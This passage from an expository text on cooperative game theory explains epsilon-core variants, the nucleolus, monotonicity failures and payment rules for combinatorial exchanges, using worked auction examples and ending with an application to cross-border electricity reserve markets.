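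The AB buyer therefore pays the full bid of 12. Seller 1 gets 6, seller 2 gets 4, and seller 3 gets 2 despite selling nothing. A core division could not give seller 3 anything, because seller 3 adds nothing to V(*N*). Karaca and colleagues show that in the least core, participants are sure to get nothing only if they add nothing to any coalition. Seller 3 adds value to some coalitions, because the AC and BC buyers cannot trade without item C.

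The money for seller 3 comes from the winning group, which creates 12 and keeps only 10. Each trading group is now short by 2, whereas paying sellers 1 and 2 equally left one group short by 4.

The smallest ε also measures how far the exchange is from having a nonempty core. If the AB buyer bids *v*, with *v* between 10 and 18, the same calculation gives ε = (18 − *v*)/3, which equals seller 3's payoff. At a bid of 15, ε is 1 and the sellers get 8, 6 and 1. When the bid reaches 18, ε is zero and the core is no longer empty.

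### Per coalition, per member or in proportion

The epsilon-core described so far allows every coalition the same shortfall, whatever its size or value. Game theorists call this the strong epsilon-core. Shapley and Shubik also defined a weak version, in which the allowance grows with the number of members |*S*|:

x(*S*) ≥ V(*S*) − ε|*S*|.

A proportional version, which Zou, Uetz and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Solutions for Maximizing Shareable Costs*, trace to Ulrich Faigle and Walter Kern, allows each coalition to fall short by the same percentage. For gains from trade, the condition is

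x(*S*) ≥ (1 − ε)V(*S*).

The per-member and proportional versions can both be solved from the result of the emptiness test. In the three-seller exchange, satisfying every coalition would take 15, with 7, 5 and 3 going to the sellers, but only 12 is available. The per-member version takes the missing 3 equally from all six participants, so ε = 0.5. The proportional version multiplies every payoff by 12/15, a shortfall of 20%.

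| Measure of shortfall | Smallest ε | Payoffs of sellers 1, 2 and 3 | Payoff of each buyer | Shortfall of the groups worth 12, 10 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per coalition | 2 | 6, 4, 2 | 0 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Per member | 0.5 | 6.5, 4.5, 2.5 | −0.5 | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 |
| Per member, no buyer below zero | 2/3 | 6, 4, 2 | 0 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Proportional | 20% | 5.6, 4, 2.4 | 0 | 2.4, 2, 1.6 |

Zou and colleagues show that the per-member calculation works for any game with an empty core. The number of participants times the smallest per-member ε equals the cost of stability, which is the outside subsidy needed to satisfy every coalition. Here the subsidy is 6 × 0.5 = 3. They work with shared costs, but the same algebra applies to shared gains. The proportional version depends only on this subsidy and V(*N*).

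The per-coalition version has no such formula. Zou and colleagues report that its smallest ε is at most *n* − 1 times the per-member figure and, if separate coalitions never lose by merging, at least √*n* times that figure. For the exchange, these bounds are 2.5 and about 1.2, and the true value is 2.

The choice of measure should depend partly on what makes leaving costly. The per-coalition version fits a fixed legal fee for drawing up a private deal. *Coalitional Games in MISO Interference Channels* (2014), which applies the idea to wireless communication, notes that each member of a larger coalition bears less of such a cost. The per-member version fits better if every member has to spend the same time or money on leaving, and the proportional version fits a percentage tax or commission on private deals.

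In an auction, the per-member version has a serious defect because it can leave bidders worse off than if they had stayed away. Here the AB buyer pays 12.5 for a package worth 12, and the two losing buyers pay 0.5 each for nothing. Young and colleagues warn that the weak nucleolus, which selects one division using per-member shortfalls, may not be individually rational when the core is empty. They also point out that it can give money to partners who contribute nothing to any coalition. This happens when ε is negative, while a positive ε makes such partners pay.

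If 24 people who want to buy nothing join the three-seller exchange, the missing 3 is divided among 30 participants and ε falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The market looks more stable only because the bystanders pay part of the missing 3.

The obvious repair is to require that nobody's payoff falls below zero. In the three-seller exchange, each trading group has three members, so their constraints add up to 24 − *b* ≥ 30 − 9ε. Since *b* cannot be negative, the smallest ε is 2/3, and the sellers again get 6, 4 and 2. The per-coalition and repaired per-member versions agree here because the groups whose constraints determine ε are all the same size.

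The per-coalition and per-member versions can give different results when coalitions differ in size. Young and colleagues imagine three towns, A, B and C, that would save $1.6 million by building a shared water supply. A and B could save $0.4 million as a pair, and so could B and C, while A and C are too far apart to save anything without B. The core is not empty, and ε is negative. The per-coalition version gives each town a third of the savings, about $0.53 million. The per-member version gives B $0.8 million and the others $0.4 million each. It requires twice as large a margin for a pair as for a single town, which favours B because B belongs to both pairs that can save money.

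Under the proportional version nobody has a negative payoff, because each participant earns zero alone and so must receive at least 80% of zero, which is zero. The proportional version also scales what a group gives up to what it could earn. Under the per-coalition version, every trading group in the exchange gives up 2, which is a quarter of what the BC buyer's group could earn but only a sixth of what the AB buyer's group could. Young and colleagues found that a proportional variant of the nucleolus passed most of their fairness tests, and thought it deserved serious consideration for water projects.

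However, a coalition deciding whether to leave will care about how much money it can gain. Under the proportional version, the AB buyer's group could gain 2.4 by leaving, more than any group could gain under the per-coalition version. If a private deal costs every group roughly the same, an organiser who mainly wants to prevent such deals should minimise the largest gain, as the per-coalition version does. The per-coalition version also charges nobody for taking part, so it is the best default unless there is evidence that the cost of leaving grows with a group's size or value.

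### How large epsilon has to be

In large markets, ε can often be small. Shapley and Shubik showed that, with enough participants, an exchange economy has an outcome that no coalition can profitably upset, even without the usual assumption that preferences are convex. Convexity means roughly that people like mixtures at least as much as extremes, and it fails when a buyer wants a whole package or nothing. In *Epsilon Cores of Games with Limited Side Payments*, Kovalenkov and Wooders (2001) describe that work as the start of research on approximate cores of large economies.

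Duplicating the three-seller exchange shows why a larger exchange helps. With two of every seller and two of every buyer, one AB trade, one AC trade and one BC trade use all six items and create a total value of 30. Both sellers in each identical pair can then receive the payoff of 7, 5 or 3 that satisfied every coalition before, so the core is not empty.

With three copies of each participant, satisfying every coalition would take 45. There are nine items and every trade uses two, so at least one item stays unsold. The best allocation leaves out one C and creates 42. The shortfall is again 3, but there are now 18 participants, so the per-member ε drops from 1/2 to 1/6. With any odd number of copies, the shortfall stays at 3 because only one item is left over, so the per-member ε shrinks as the market grows.

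Kovalenkov and Wooders (1999), in *An explicit bound on ε for nonemptiness of ε-cores of games*, turn this reasoning into a formula for the per-member version. They assume that separate coalitions never lose by merging, and describe a market by five numbers:

- *T*, the number of types of participant;
- δ, the largest difference per coalition member that swapping participants of the same type can make to a coalition's value;
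- *B*, the size of the largest group needed to achieve nearly all the gains from trade;
- β, the loss per member from using only groups of that size;
- *C*, the highest value per member that any coalition can create.

The epsilon-core is then certain to be non-empty if

ε ≥ K(*T*, *B*) × *C*/*n* + δ + β,

where K(*T*, *B*) is the sum, over *l* from 1 to *B*, of (*T* + *l* − 1)! / ((*T* − 1)! (*l* − 1)!).

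The proof starts from the balanced weights that give the highest weighted total. When many participants are alike, we can count groups by their mix of types and add up the weights of all groups with the same mix. If the weights for one mix add up to 7.5, seven of those groups can form and only the remaining half is lost. The number of possible mixes depends on *T* and *B* but not on *n*, and the lost fractions are together worth at most K(*T*, *B*) × *C*. Dividing this limit by *n* gives the first term of the bound. The other two terms allow for participants who are only roughly alike and for groups that are only nearly large enough.

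One of their examples has two types of participant, and all gains come from pairs worth at most 1. K is 8 and *C* is 1/2, so the bound is 4/*n*, or 0.04 per member in a market of 100. This bound can still be larger than necessary. If any two participants are worth exactly 1 together and *n* is odd, one participant is left over and the missing amount is 1/2. An ε of 1/(2*n*) is then enough, which is an eighth of the bound.

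The bound is too loose to be useful in a small combinatorial auction. All six participants in the three-seller exchange are different, so *T* = 6. The trading groups have three members, so *B* = 3, and the most valuable group creates 12/3 = 4 per member. K(6, 3) is 6 + 42 + 168 = 216, which gives a bound of 216 × 4/6 = 144 per member. The true figure is 0.5, and the whole market is worth only 12. The bound would fall to 0.5 only with 288 copies of each participant.

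Real package auctions are likely to violate the assumptions in two ways. First, bidders in a spectrum auction may have different networks and want different licences, so few are close substitutes. Second, a bid for many items with separate owners needs a large trading group. In the example, raising *B* from 3 to 6 increases K from 216 to 4,752. *An exact bound on epsilon for nonemptiness of epsilon cores of games* (2001) gives a tighter bound that some examples reach, but it too is small only in large markets where most participants have many close substitutes and small groups can achieve nearly all the gains.

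These bounds also guarantee less stability than they seem to, because they limit a coalition's shortfall per member and not its total shortfall. In the market with three copies of each participant, any two complete copies of the original group could earn 30 on their own. The three possible pairs of copies receive on average two thirds of 42, which is 28. At least one pair, with 12 participants, is therefore short by 2 or more, so the per-coalition ε is no lower than in the original exchange. With five copies it is at least 2.4, and with larger odd numbers it approaches 3. An organiser who worries about large groups leaving cannot assume that a bigger market solves the problem.

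A small per-member ε also permits very unequal treatment. Kovalenkov and Wooders consider *n* identical men and *n* identical women, where each couple is worth 1. If everyone gives up ε and one person receives all of it, that person ends up with 2*n*ε more than anyone else of the same sex, and the division is still in the epsilon-core. With 1,000 men, 1,000 women and ε = 0.01, the difference is 20, although a couple is worth only 1. The core of this market is non-empty and gives identical people identical payoffs, so the inequality comes entirely from tolerating more instability than necessary. An organiser should therefore calculate the smallest ε from the actual bids rather than choose one because it looks small.

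## Choosing one division: the nucleolus

The smallest ε determined every payoff in the three-seller exchange, but it often leaves some payoffs undetermined. Suppose seller 4 joins the exchange with an item D, and a new buyer bids 6 for it. Seller 4 places no value on D, no other buyer wants it, and the new buyer wants nothing else. The best allocation now yields 12 from A and B and 6 from D, so V(*N*) = 18. The smallest ε is still 2, and sellers 1, 2 and 3 still get 6, 4 and 2. But the least core allows any price for D from 0 to 6, and the organiser has to choose one.

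The least core leaves the price open because it limits only the largest excess, and no price in this range raises any excess above 2. In *The nucleolus of a characteristic function game*, Schmeidler (1969) proposed starting with the divisions that minimize the largest excess, then keeping those with the smallest second-largest excess, then the smallest third-largest, and so on. Only one division remains, which Schmeidler called the nucleolus.

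### Comparing lists of excesses

To compare two divisions, we calculate the excess of every coalition other than *N* under each division and sort each set of excesses from largest to smallest. The better division has the smaller excess at the first place where the two lists differ.

*The nucleolus*, a set of lecture notes, gives an example in which three players divide 8. Players 1 and 2 are worth 5 together, each of the other pairs is worth 6, and each player alone is worth nothing. If the players get 3, 3 and 2, the sorted excesses are 1, 1, −1, −2, −3, −3. If they get 2, 3 and 3, the excesses are 1, 0, 0, −2, −3, −3. The largest excess is 1 in both cases, but the second-largest falls from 1 to 0, so the second division is better. The nucleolus improves on both by giving the players 7/3, 7/3 and 10/3, which leaves every pair short by only 1/3.

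The comparison allows no trade-offs. A division that lowers the largest excess by a cent beats one that lowers all the others by a dollar. This makes sense if the organiser mainly fears that the most dissatisfied group will leave, but less sense if many moderately dissatisfied groups are just as dangerous.

### Nucleolus and prenucleolus

The nucleolus is the best division among those that satisfy individual rationality. If we drop this requirement and compare all divisions of V(*N*), the best one is called the prenucleolus. *The Nucleolus, the Kernel, and the Bargaining Set* (Iñarra, Serrano and Shimomura, 2019) uses "nucleolus" for both.

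The prenucleolus and the nucleolus can differ, as in the earlier example from *Cooperative Games*, where three players divide 4 and the least core gives player 1 nothing. The next comparison narrows the choice to 0, 1.5 and 2.5, which is the prenucleolus. The nucleolus is 1, 2 and 1, because only that division gives everyone what they could earn alone. Giving player 1 that amount leaves players 2 and 3, who are worth 5 together, short by 2 instead of 1.

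If the players' separate values add up to more than V(*N*), no division is individually rational and there is no nucleolus. The prenucleolus exists in every game, as *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Computing the Nucleolus* (2025) notes.

An organiser of an exchange can ignore the distinction between the nucleolus and the prenucleolus. The prenucleolus always lies in the least core, and nobody has a negative payoff in the least core of an exchange, so the prenucleolus is individually rational. *On Assignment Games*, by Raghavan and Sudhölter, gives the general condition for this, which is that a participant who joins a coalition must raise its value by at least what that participant is worth alone.

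### Why there is exactly one

Excesses change continuously with payoffs, and the individually rational divisions form a closed and bounded set, so some division achieves the smallest possible largest excess. The divisions that achieve it also form a closed and bounded set, so some of them achieve the smallest second-largest excess. Repeating this step for each remaining excess leaves at least one division.

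Two different divisions cannot share the best list. Suppose they did, and let *L* be the first level down the list at which they have different coalitions. Because their lists are identical, both have the same number of coalitions at *L*. In the division halfway between them, each coalition's excess is the average of its two old values, so everything above *L* stays the same. A coalition stays at *L* only if it was there under both divisions, and fewer coalitions meet that condition than were at *L* under either one. The others drop below *L*, so the halfway division has a better list than either original, which contradicts the assumption that theirs was the best.

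The nucleolus of an exchange lies in the least core because the comparison starts with the largest excess. If the core is not empty, some division has no positive excess, so the nucleolus has none either and lies in the core. An organiser can therefore apply the same rule to every auction without first checking whether the core is empty.

Because the nucleolus is unique, it also gives identical participants equal payoffs, which the epsilon-core does not guarantee. Swapping the payoffs of two such participants would produce a division with the same sorted list. Only one division has the best list, so the two payoffs must be equal.

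### One linear program after another

The usual way to find the nucleolus is to solve a sequence of linear programs. The first is the one that finds the least core. Its solutions may still differ from one another, but some coalitions have the same excess in all of them. Fix those excesses, and solve

minimise ε, subject to x(*N*) = V(*N*), the excesses fixed so far, and x(*S*) ≥ V(*S*) − ε for every other coalition *S*.

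Then fix the excesses that can no longer change in this program, and repeat until only one division is left.

*Cooperative Games* proves that each program fixes the excess of at least one more coalition, so the procedure always finishes. Suppose instead that each remaining coalition had an excess below ε in at least one solution. The average of these solutions would also solve the program, and every remaining coalition would have an excess below ε in it, so ε could have been smaller. If the organiser fixes every excess that has become constant, each program also removes at least one way of moving money between participants, so *n* programs are always enough.

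In the exchange with item D, let *t* be the total payoff of seller 4 and the D buyer, and let *b* be the total payoff of the other three buyers. The constraints for the three trading groups add up to

2(18 − *t*) − *b* ≥ 30 − 3ε.

Each trading group could also leave with seller 4 and the D buyer, who would bring another 6 in value and would have to give up *t*. The constraints for these three larger groups add up to

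2(18 − *t*) − *b* + 3*t* ≥ 48 − 3ε.

Adding the first inequality to twice the second gives ε ≥ 2 + *b*/3. The smallest ε is therefore 2, which requires *b* = 0 and *t* = 6. Sellers 1, 2 and 3 get 6, 4 and 2 as before, and seller 4 and the D buyer share the 6 they create. Their split depends on the price *p* of D.

If a coalition contains both seller 4 and the D buyer, or neither, its excess is the same at every price. The other 128 coalitions contain exactly one of the two, and the largest excesses among them belong to trading groups that seller 4 or the D buyer has joined.

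| Coalition | Excess at price *p* | *p* = 0 | *p* = 3 | *p* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading group | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Trading group and seller 4 | 2 − *p* | 2 | −1 | −4 |
| Trading group and D buyer | *p* − 4 | −4 | −1 | 2 |
| Seller 4 and D buyer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second program minimises the larger of 2 − *p* and *p* − 4. They are equal at *p* = 3, where both are −1, so the D buyer pays 3.

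*Cooperative Games* describes a slower variant, which fixes only the coalitions whose excess equals ε in every solution. This variant has not yet fixed the coalition of seller 4 and the D buyer, whose excess is 0 at every price, so the second program cannot get ε below 0. The second program narrows the price to between 2 and 4, and a third sets it at 3. Both variants end at the same division, and both still require the value of every coalition.

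### Checking a proposed division

In 1971, Elon Kohlberg published a test for whether a proposed division is the prenucleolus. The first step is to look for balanced weights, as in the Bondareva-Shapley test, but the weights must be positive for every coalition with the largest excess and zero for all others. The next step is to add the coalitions with the next-largest excess and look for new weights, and this repeats down the list, with the same rule applied to the larger set each time. The division is the prenucleolus if and only if suitable weights exist at every level, as Iñarra and colleagues explain.

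The test works because, when balanced weights exist, none of these coalitions can gain unless another loses. Moving money between participants leaves the total unchanged, so the weighted sum of the coalitions' changes is zero. If there are no such weights, the organiser can help at least one of the coalitions without hurting the rest, so the proposed division was not the best.

At payoffs of 6, 4 and 2 in the original three-seller exchange, 12 coalitions have an excess of 2. They are the three trading groups, each by itself or with one or both of the buyers it does not need. Every participant belongs to eight of the 12, so a weight of 1/8 on each coalition passes the test. The total payoffs of these 12 coalitions determine each participant's payoff, so moving any money would lower the total for at least one of them, and there is no need to check the lower levels.

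A price of 2 for item D fails the test. The trading groups with seller 4 then have an excess of 0, while those with the D buyer have −2. At level 0, the test includes some coalitions with seller 4 but not the D buyer, and none with the D buyer but not seller 4. The weights of seller 4's coalitions therefore add up to more than the weights of the D buyer's coalitions, so the two sums cannot both be 1.

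*Simplifying the Kohlberg Criterion on the Nucleolus* (2016) presents the test as a step-by-step algorithm. It also covers games in which the nucleolus differs from the prenucleolus because of individual rationality. To do so, it puts the participants who receive exactly what they could earn alone in a separate collection.

### Equal complaints, unequal payoffs

Supporters often present the nucleolus as fair as well as stable. Iñarra and colleagues compare it to John Rawls's principle of helping the worst-off first, with every coalition counted as a separate member of society.

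The nucleolus has an old precedent in the Talmud, which considers three creditors who claim 100, 200 and 300 from an estate too small to pay them all. It splits an estate of 100 equally and an estate of 300 in proportion to the claims, but it splits an estate of 200 into 50, 75 and 75, which scholars long attributed to a copying error. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler showed in 1985 that all three divisions are the nucleolus of a game in which the value of a group of creditors is whatever remains of the estate after everyone else has been paid in full.

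In these divisions, any two creditors also split their combined share by the same rule. Each concedes to the other the part he does not claim, and they divide the rest equally. When the estate is 200, the first two creditors receive 125 between them. The first claims only 100, so he concedes 25 to the second. They split the other 100 equally, which gives the first creditor 50 and the second 75.

The price of D follows the same pattern. Each trading group is short by 2. In principle, seller 4 and the D buyer could each leave with a trading group, pay its members what they get now and keep the extra 2. Each can therefore claim 2 of the 6 that they share, and they split the remaining 2 equally, so both get 3.

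This agreement between the whole division and what smaller groups would negotiate is called consistency. A. I. Sobolev proved in 1975 that the prenucleolus is the only rule that always selects exactly one division, is consistent, ignores participants' names, and adjusts correctly if we change the unit of money or give someone a fixed sum. *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Computing the Nucleolus* notes that consistency alone does not single out the prenucleolus. The core is also consistent, but it can contain many divisions or none.

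The nucleolus can give participants unequal payoffs. In an example from Iñarra and colleagues, three players divide 42, and the pairs are worth 20, 30 and 40. An equal split of 14 each gives players 2 and 3 a total that is 12 less than their pair is worth. The nucleolus gives the players 4, 14 and 24, so every pair is short by 2. Player 3 gets six times as much as player 1 because they belong to the two most valuable pairs.

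*Designing entry-monotone risk-sharing pools* (2026) defends such differences as rewards for being hard to replace in groups that share risks, where the nucleolus favours the participant whose absence would cost everyone the most. The three-seller exchange shows that this defence can fail when the core is empty. The AB buyer gets nothing, although the best trade without it would be worth 10 instead of 12. Seller 3 gets 2 because it can disrupt the winning trade, even though the best trade without it would still be worth 12.

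The rule that Cheng and colleagues proposed for auctions with one seller applies the worst-off-first principle to bidders, whereas the nucleolus applies it to coalitions. In their example, three winners bid 2 each for items a, b and c. Their rule gives each winner a payoff of 1, so each pays 1 and the seller collects 3. The nucleolus gives each winner a payoff of 2/3, so each pays 4/3 and the seller collects 4.

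The difference comes from coalitions that include the seller. The seller, the winner of c and the loser who bid 2 for a and b could create a value of 4 by themselves. If each winner has a payoff of 1, this coalition gets exactly 4. The nucleolus raises the payments until the coalition gets 2/3 more than it could create by itself, which is the same margin each winner has alone. It gives the margins of coalitions with the seller the same weight as other margins, while the bidders' rule only requires that these coalitions have no reason to leave.

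For an auctioneer who wants to treat bidders evenly, the rule by Cheng and colleagues is the better choice as long as the core is not empty. With *w* winners, it guarantees each winner at least 1/*w* of the highest payoff they could get in the core. In their simulations, it left only 1.69% of winners with a payoff of zero. The bidders' total payoff was 147, compared with 174 under the minimum-revenue rule. *A New Approach to Fair Distribution of Welfare* (2019) also prefers a worst-off-first rule for individuals, though it calls the nucleolus a reasonable alternative.

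When the core is empty, an organiser could apply the bidders' rule to the least core, sometimes with a different result from the nucleolus. Suppose another buyer bids 4 for item D, so that the least core now requires a price between 4 and 6. The nucleolus sets the price at 5, halfway between the two, which guards against either side of the sale leaving. Evening out payoffs would set it at 4, because the D buyer gains less than seller 4 at every price in the range, and a lower price helps the buyer. The nucleolus better fits the purpose of relaxing the core, which is to prevent groups from leaving, but the organiser should not describe its payments as equal treatment of bidders.

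The prices fall halfway because the nucleolus always lies in a set called the kernel. Atay, Núñez and Solymosi, in *A note on the non-coincidence of the core and the bargaining set*, describe the kernel as a balance of bargaining power between every two participants. For any pair, the largest excess among coalitions that include the first but not the second equals the largest among those that include the second but not the first. For seller 4 and the D buyer, this condition is 2 − *p* = *p* − 4, the equation that set the original price.

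### When a better deal lowers a payoff

If the AB buyer in the three-seller exchange raises its bid from 12 to 15, V(*N*) rises by 3 but seller 3's payoff falls from 2 to 1. That seems reasonable because seller 3 has no part in the improved trade and is now less able to disrupt it. It is harder to accept that people can lose when a coalition they belong to becomes more valuable.

In 1974, Nimrod Megiddo found a nine-player example in which the nucleolus gives one player less when there is more to share. Britvin and Tarashnina show in *On Monotonicity of the SM-nucleolus and the α-nucleolus* that when the total to be shared, V(*N*), rises from 12 to 13 and every other coalition keeps its value, player 6's payoff falls from 2 to 1.89 and everyone else's rises.

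Player 6's loss follows from treating coalitions equally. At first, the most dissatisfied coalitions are each short by 3. When V(*N*) rises by 1, each of them gets another 1/3. Players 1, 2 and 3 form one of these coalitions, so they gain 1/9 each. Players 1 and 4 form another, so player 4 must gain 2/9, and player 5 gains 2/9 for the same reason. But players 4, 5 and 6 also form one of these coalitions, so they can gain only 3/9 in total. Players 4 and 5 have already gained 4/9, so player 6 loses 1/9.

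Megiddo's example could not arise in an exchange. Players 1 and 4 are together worth 6, as are players 2 and 5, and players 7, 8 and 9. In a market these three groups could trade separately and create 18, so V(*N*) could not be 12. But Hokari (2000), in *The nucleolus is not aggregate-monotonic on the domain of convex games*, found the same failure with only four players in convex games, where a participant adds at least as much to a large coalition as to a smaller one inside it. Those games always have a non-empty core.

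In an exchange, V(*N*) can rise without raising the value of any smaller coalition only if the new best allocation needs every participant. Usually a new bid raises the value of some smaller coalitions too, which can harm the bidder who makes it. Suppose seller 1 owns item A and seller 2 owns item B. Buyer P bids 10 for A or 6 for B, and buyer Q bids 6 for A or 10 for B. Selling A to P and B to Q creates a total value of 20, and by symmetry the nucleolus gives each of the four participants 5.

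Now P adds a bid of 20 for both items together. V(*N*) is still 20, but the sellers and P can create all of it without Q, so Q gets nothing in the core. Seller 2 could still create 10 with Q and must therefore get 10. Seller 1 could create 6 with Q and must get at least 6, which leaves at most 4 for P. The nucleolus gives P 2. P's new bid has made Q unnecessary, but P gets 3 less than before because the sellers take the whole gain.

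Other rules that choose from the core have the same problem. Izquierdo and Rafels prove this for four or more participants in *Coalitionally Monotonic Set-solutions for Cooperative TU Games*, using markets of this kind. In the example above, any three of the four participants are initially worth 10 together. If the value of one trio rises to 20, the core limits one of its members to 4, as it did with P. The limited member is different for each of the four trios. A rule under which nobody ever loses when their own coalition's value rises would therefore have to give each participant at most 4 in the original market. That adds up to at most 16, but the core has to distribute 20.

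Researchers disagree about how much this failure matters. Tauman and Zapechelnyuk, in *On (non-) monotonicity of cooperative solutions*, note that known examples in which someone gets less when there is more to share are scarce and have lacked an economic interpretation. They construct a four-player game from a class of economic settings in which they find the monotonicity requirement itself unappealing. The nucleolus also does better in some markets. Devanur, Azar and colleagues, in *Monotonicity in Bargaining Networks*, prove that it satisfies a monotonicity condition they define for people who bargain with their neighbours in a network.

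Megiddo's player 6 would not have lost under the version of the nucleolus that divides each coalition's excess by its number of members. Iñarra and colleagues report that nobody loses under this version when only V(*N*) rises, although players can still lose when a smaller coalition's value rises. In an exchange with an empty core, however, it can charge bidders who win nothing, as the per-member epsilon-core did. Izquierdo and Rafels quote Maschler's advice that anyone who considers monotonicity essential should sometimes discard the core and should not recommend the nucleolus.

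## Turning payoffs into payments

The nucleolus gives every participant a payoff, but the organiser has to collect and pay out money. To convert one into the other, the organiser uses the values that participants reported in their bids:

buyer's payment = value of the items bought − payoff,

seller's receipt = reserve value of the items sold + payoff.

The reserve value is the least a seller would accept for the items. A participant who both buys and sells pays the value of what they get, minus the reserve value of what they give up, minus their payoff. If the result is negative, they receive money. The same conversion works for any division of V(*N*), including those in the core and the least core.

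Because the payoffs add up to V(*N*), the payments always balance, and the organiser neither adds money nor keeps any.

*Achieving Budget-Balance with Vickrey-Based Payment Schemes in Combinatorial Exchanges* (Parkes, Kalagnanam and Eso, 2001) gives an example in which two sellers own one item each, with reserve values of 10 and 5. Two buyers each want both items and bid 51 and 40. Selling to the higher bidder creates a gain of 51 − 15 = 36. The sellers could create 40 − 15 = 25 with the other buyer, so the winning buyer can get at most 11 in the core. The nucleolus gives the winning buyer half of that, 5.50, and each seller 15.25. The buyer therefore pays 51 − 5.50 = 45.50. The sellers receive their reserve values plus 15.25 each, or 25.25 and 20.25.

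Parkes and colleagues also mention splitting the gain equally. Each of the three traders would then get 12, and the buyer would pay 39. But the losing buyer offered 40, so the sellers could do better by selling to that buyer.

In the three-seller exchange, all reserve values are zero, so each seller's payment equals its payoff. The AB buyer pays 12, and the sellers receive 6, 4 and 2, even though seller 3 keeps item C.

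### Paying participants who trade nothing

The core rules out a payment like seller 3's, and individual package prices can then replace all side payments, as Grosz and Vanoli showed. In the least core, package prices may not be enough. Seller 3 sells no package to put a price on, so the organiser has to collect 12 from the buyer, pay 10 to the sellers of A and B, and pay the other 2 to seller 3 separately.

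There is a limit to such payments. In the least core, the coalition of everyone except participant *i* gets at least V(*N* without *i*) − ε. The payoff left for *i* is therefore at most

V(*N*) − V(*N* without *i*) + ε,

which is *i*'s VCG payoff plus ε. If *i* is a non-trader, meaning someone who neither buys nor sells in the chosen allocation, the same trades can go ahead without *i*. The VCG payoff is then zero, and *i* can get at most ε.

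*A market-based approach for enabling inter-area reserve exchange* (Karaca, Delikaraoglou and Kamgarpour, 2021) proves the same limit for groups. In the least core, the total payoff of any group *S* smaller than *N* is at most V(*N*) − V(*N* without *S*) + ε. The traders alone can create all of V(*N*), so the non-traders together can get at most ε, however many there are. In the three-seller exchange, ε is 2, and seller 3 gets all of it. Sellers 1 and 2 are also at their limits, each getting 2 more than their VCG payoffs of 4 and 2.

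Telser's two airlines show that paying a non-trader can be reasonable. The small airline flies the travellers who bid 60 and 70, at a cost of 85, and the traveller who bid 55 stays at home. The smallest ε is 3.75, and the least core contains only one division:

| Participant | Payoff | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Small airline | 13.75 | receives 98.75 |
| Traveller who bid 70 | 18.75 | pays 51.25 |
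| Traveller who bid 60 | 8.75 | pays 51.25 |
| Traveller who bid 55 | 3.75 | receives 3.75 |
| Large airline | 0 | none |

Both passengers pay the same fare, although the rule does not require equal fares. The traveller who stays at home would have gained 55 − 51.25 = 3.75 from flying at that fare, and receives this amount as compensation. Seller 3's payment is harder to explain to the others, because the winning buyer had no use for item C.

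### What it costs to forbid these payments

An organiser may want a rule that non-traders neither pay nor receive anything. In the three-seller exchange, seller 3 and the two losing buyers would then get zero. Seller 1 would need at least 10 − ε to turn down the AC buyer's group, and seller 2 would need at least 8 − ε to turn down the BC buyer's group. Only 12 is available for the two of them, so

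18 − 2ε ≤ 12, or ε ≥ 3.

The sellers receive 7, 5 and 0, and the AB buyer still pays 12. The winning group now keeps all the value it creates, but each of the other two trading groups could gain 3 by leaving, up from 2. If the AB buyer bids *v*, with *v* between 10 and 18, the ban raises the smallest ε by half, from (18 − *v*)/3 to (18 − *v*)/2.

For the airlines, the ban raises ε from 3.75 to 5 and lowers the fare to 50. Two travellers then fly for 50 each, while the traveller who offered 55 gets nothing.

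Lindsay proposes a different rule under which losing bidders neither pay nor receive anything, on the grounds that people who contribute nothing to the gains from trade should not share in them. The winners join the market one at a time, with all losing bidders already present. Each winner's payoff is the value they add on joining, averaged over every possible order. In the three-seller exchange, this gives about 6.67 to seller 1, 4.67 to seller 2 and 0.67 to the AB buyer. The largest excess is 3.33, slightly more than 3, the minimum possible when non-traders get nothing.

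An organiser who mainly fears private deals should be willing to pay non-traders, because banning such payments makes the most tempting private deal more profitable. A public agency may still prefer the ban if it would struggle to justify paying a company that sold nothing. Even without the ban, participants are not paid just for turning up. In the least core of an exchange, a seller whose item nobody wants gets nothing, because it adds nothing to any coalition.

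### VCG payments in an exchange

The VCG payoffs in the three-seller exchange are 4, 2 and 0 for the sellers and 2 for the AB buyer. The buyer therefore pays 10, seller 1 receives 4, seller 2 receives 2, and the organiser keeps the remaining 4.

| Rule | AB buyer pays | Sellers 1, 2 and 3 receive | Organiser keeps | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 10 | 4, 2, 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Least core and nucleolus | 12 | 6, 4, 2 | 0 | 2 |
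| Smallest ε with nothing for non-traders | 12 | 7, 5, 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Lindsay's rule | 11.33 | 6.67, 4.67, 0 | 0 | 3.33 |

The AB buyer would prefer the VCG rule, but the sellers would do much worse. Sellers 1 and 3 and the AC buyer could create 10 by themselves but would get only 4 under VCG.

When the organiser makes a profit under the VCG rule, the VCG payoffs add up to less than V(*N*), so the core is empty. The core can also be empty when the organiser makes a loss, as happens when the AB buyer bids 16 and the organiser loses 4.

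Losses are more common in exchanges. In the example from Parkes and colleagues, nothing can be sold without both sellers, so each has a VCG payoff of 36, the entire gain from trade. The winning buyer's VCG payoff is 11. The buyer pays 40 and the sellers receive 46 and 41, so somebody would have to cover the deficit of 47.

To avoid the loss, Parkes and colleagues recommend the Threshold rule. It lowers every VCG payoff by the same amount, but never below zero, until the payoffs add up to V(*N*). Here the reduction is 18, which leaves each seller with 18 and the buyer with nothing. The buyer pays 51, and the sellers receive 28 and 23. This outcome is in the core, but the rule does not check what coalitions could earn. It also leaves any organiser's profit in place, because its budget condition only rules out a loss. In the three-seller exchange it would leave the VCG payments unchanged, and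 two trading groups could gain 6 by leaving.

### An auction for cross-border electricity capacity

Karaca and colleagues apply the least core to a market whose participants make shared decisions about a network. Electricity operators need reserves, such as power plants that can quickly raise or lower their output when wind power or demand differs from the forecast. European countries trade energy together a day ahead, but each operator buys its reserves separately. To use a neighbour's reserves, operators must keep part of a cross-border line free, which leaves less for the energy market.

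In their earlier paper on reserve exchange, Karaca and colleagues cite a European Commission study that valued coordinated balancing at €1.7 billion to €3.8 billion over ten years. They also report that no law requires operators to take part. Just two operators can apply for a reserve exchange, so a small group can realistically go ahead without the others.

The participants in the proposed auction are areas, each a country or region including its operator, generators and consumers. Each area reports how much its costs would fall or rise for every possible combination of reserve shares on the lines that connect it to its neighbours. The organiser then chooses the shares with the highest total value. An area that loses from the chosen plan can receive money from the others.

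The share chosen for a line applies to the areas at both ends, and both must agree to change it. A coalition can therefore change the share only on lines with both ends inside it. All other lines keep their current shares, so an area by itself is worth zero.

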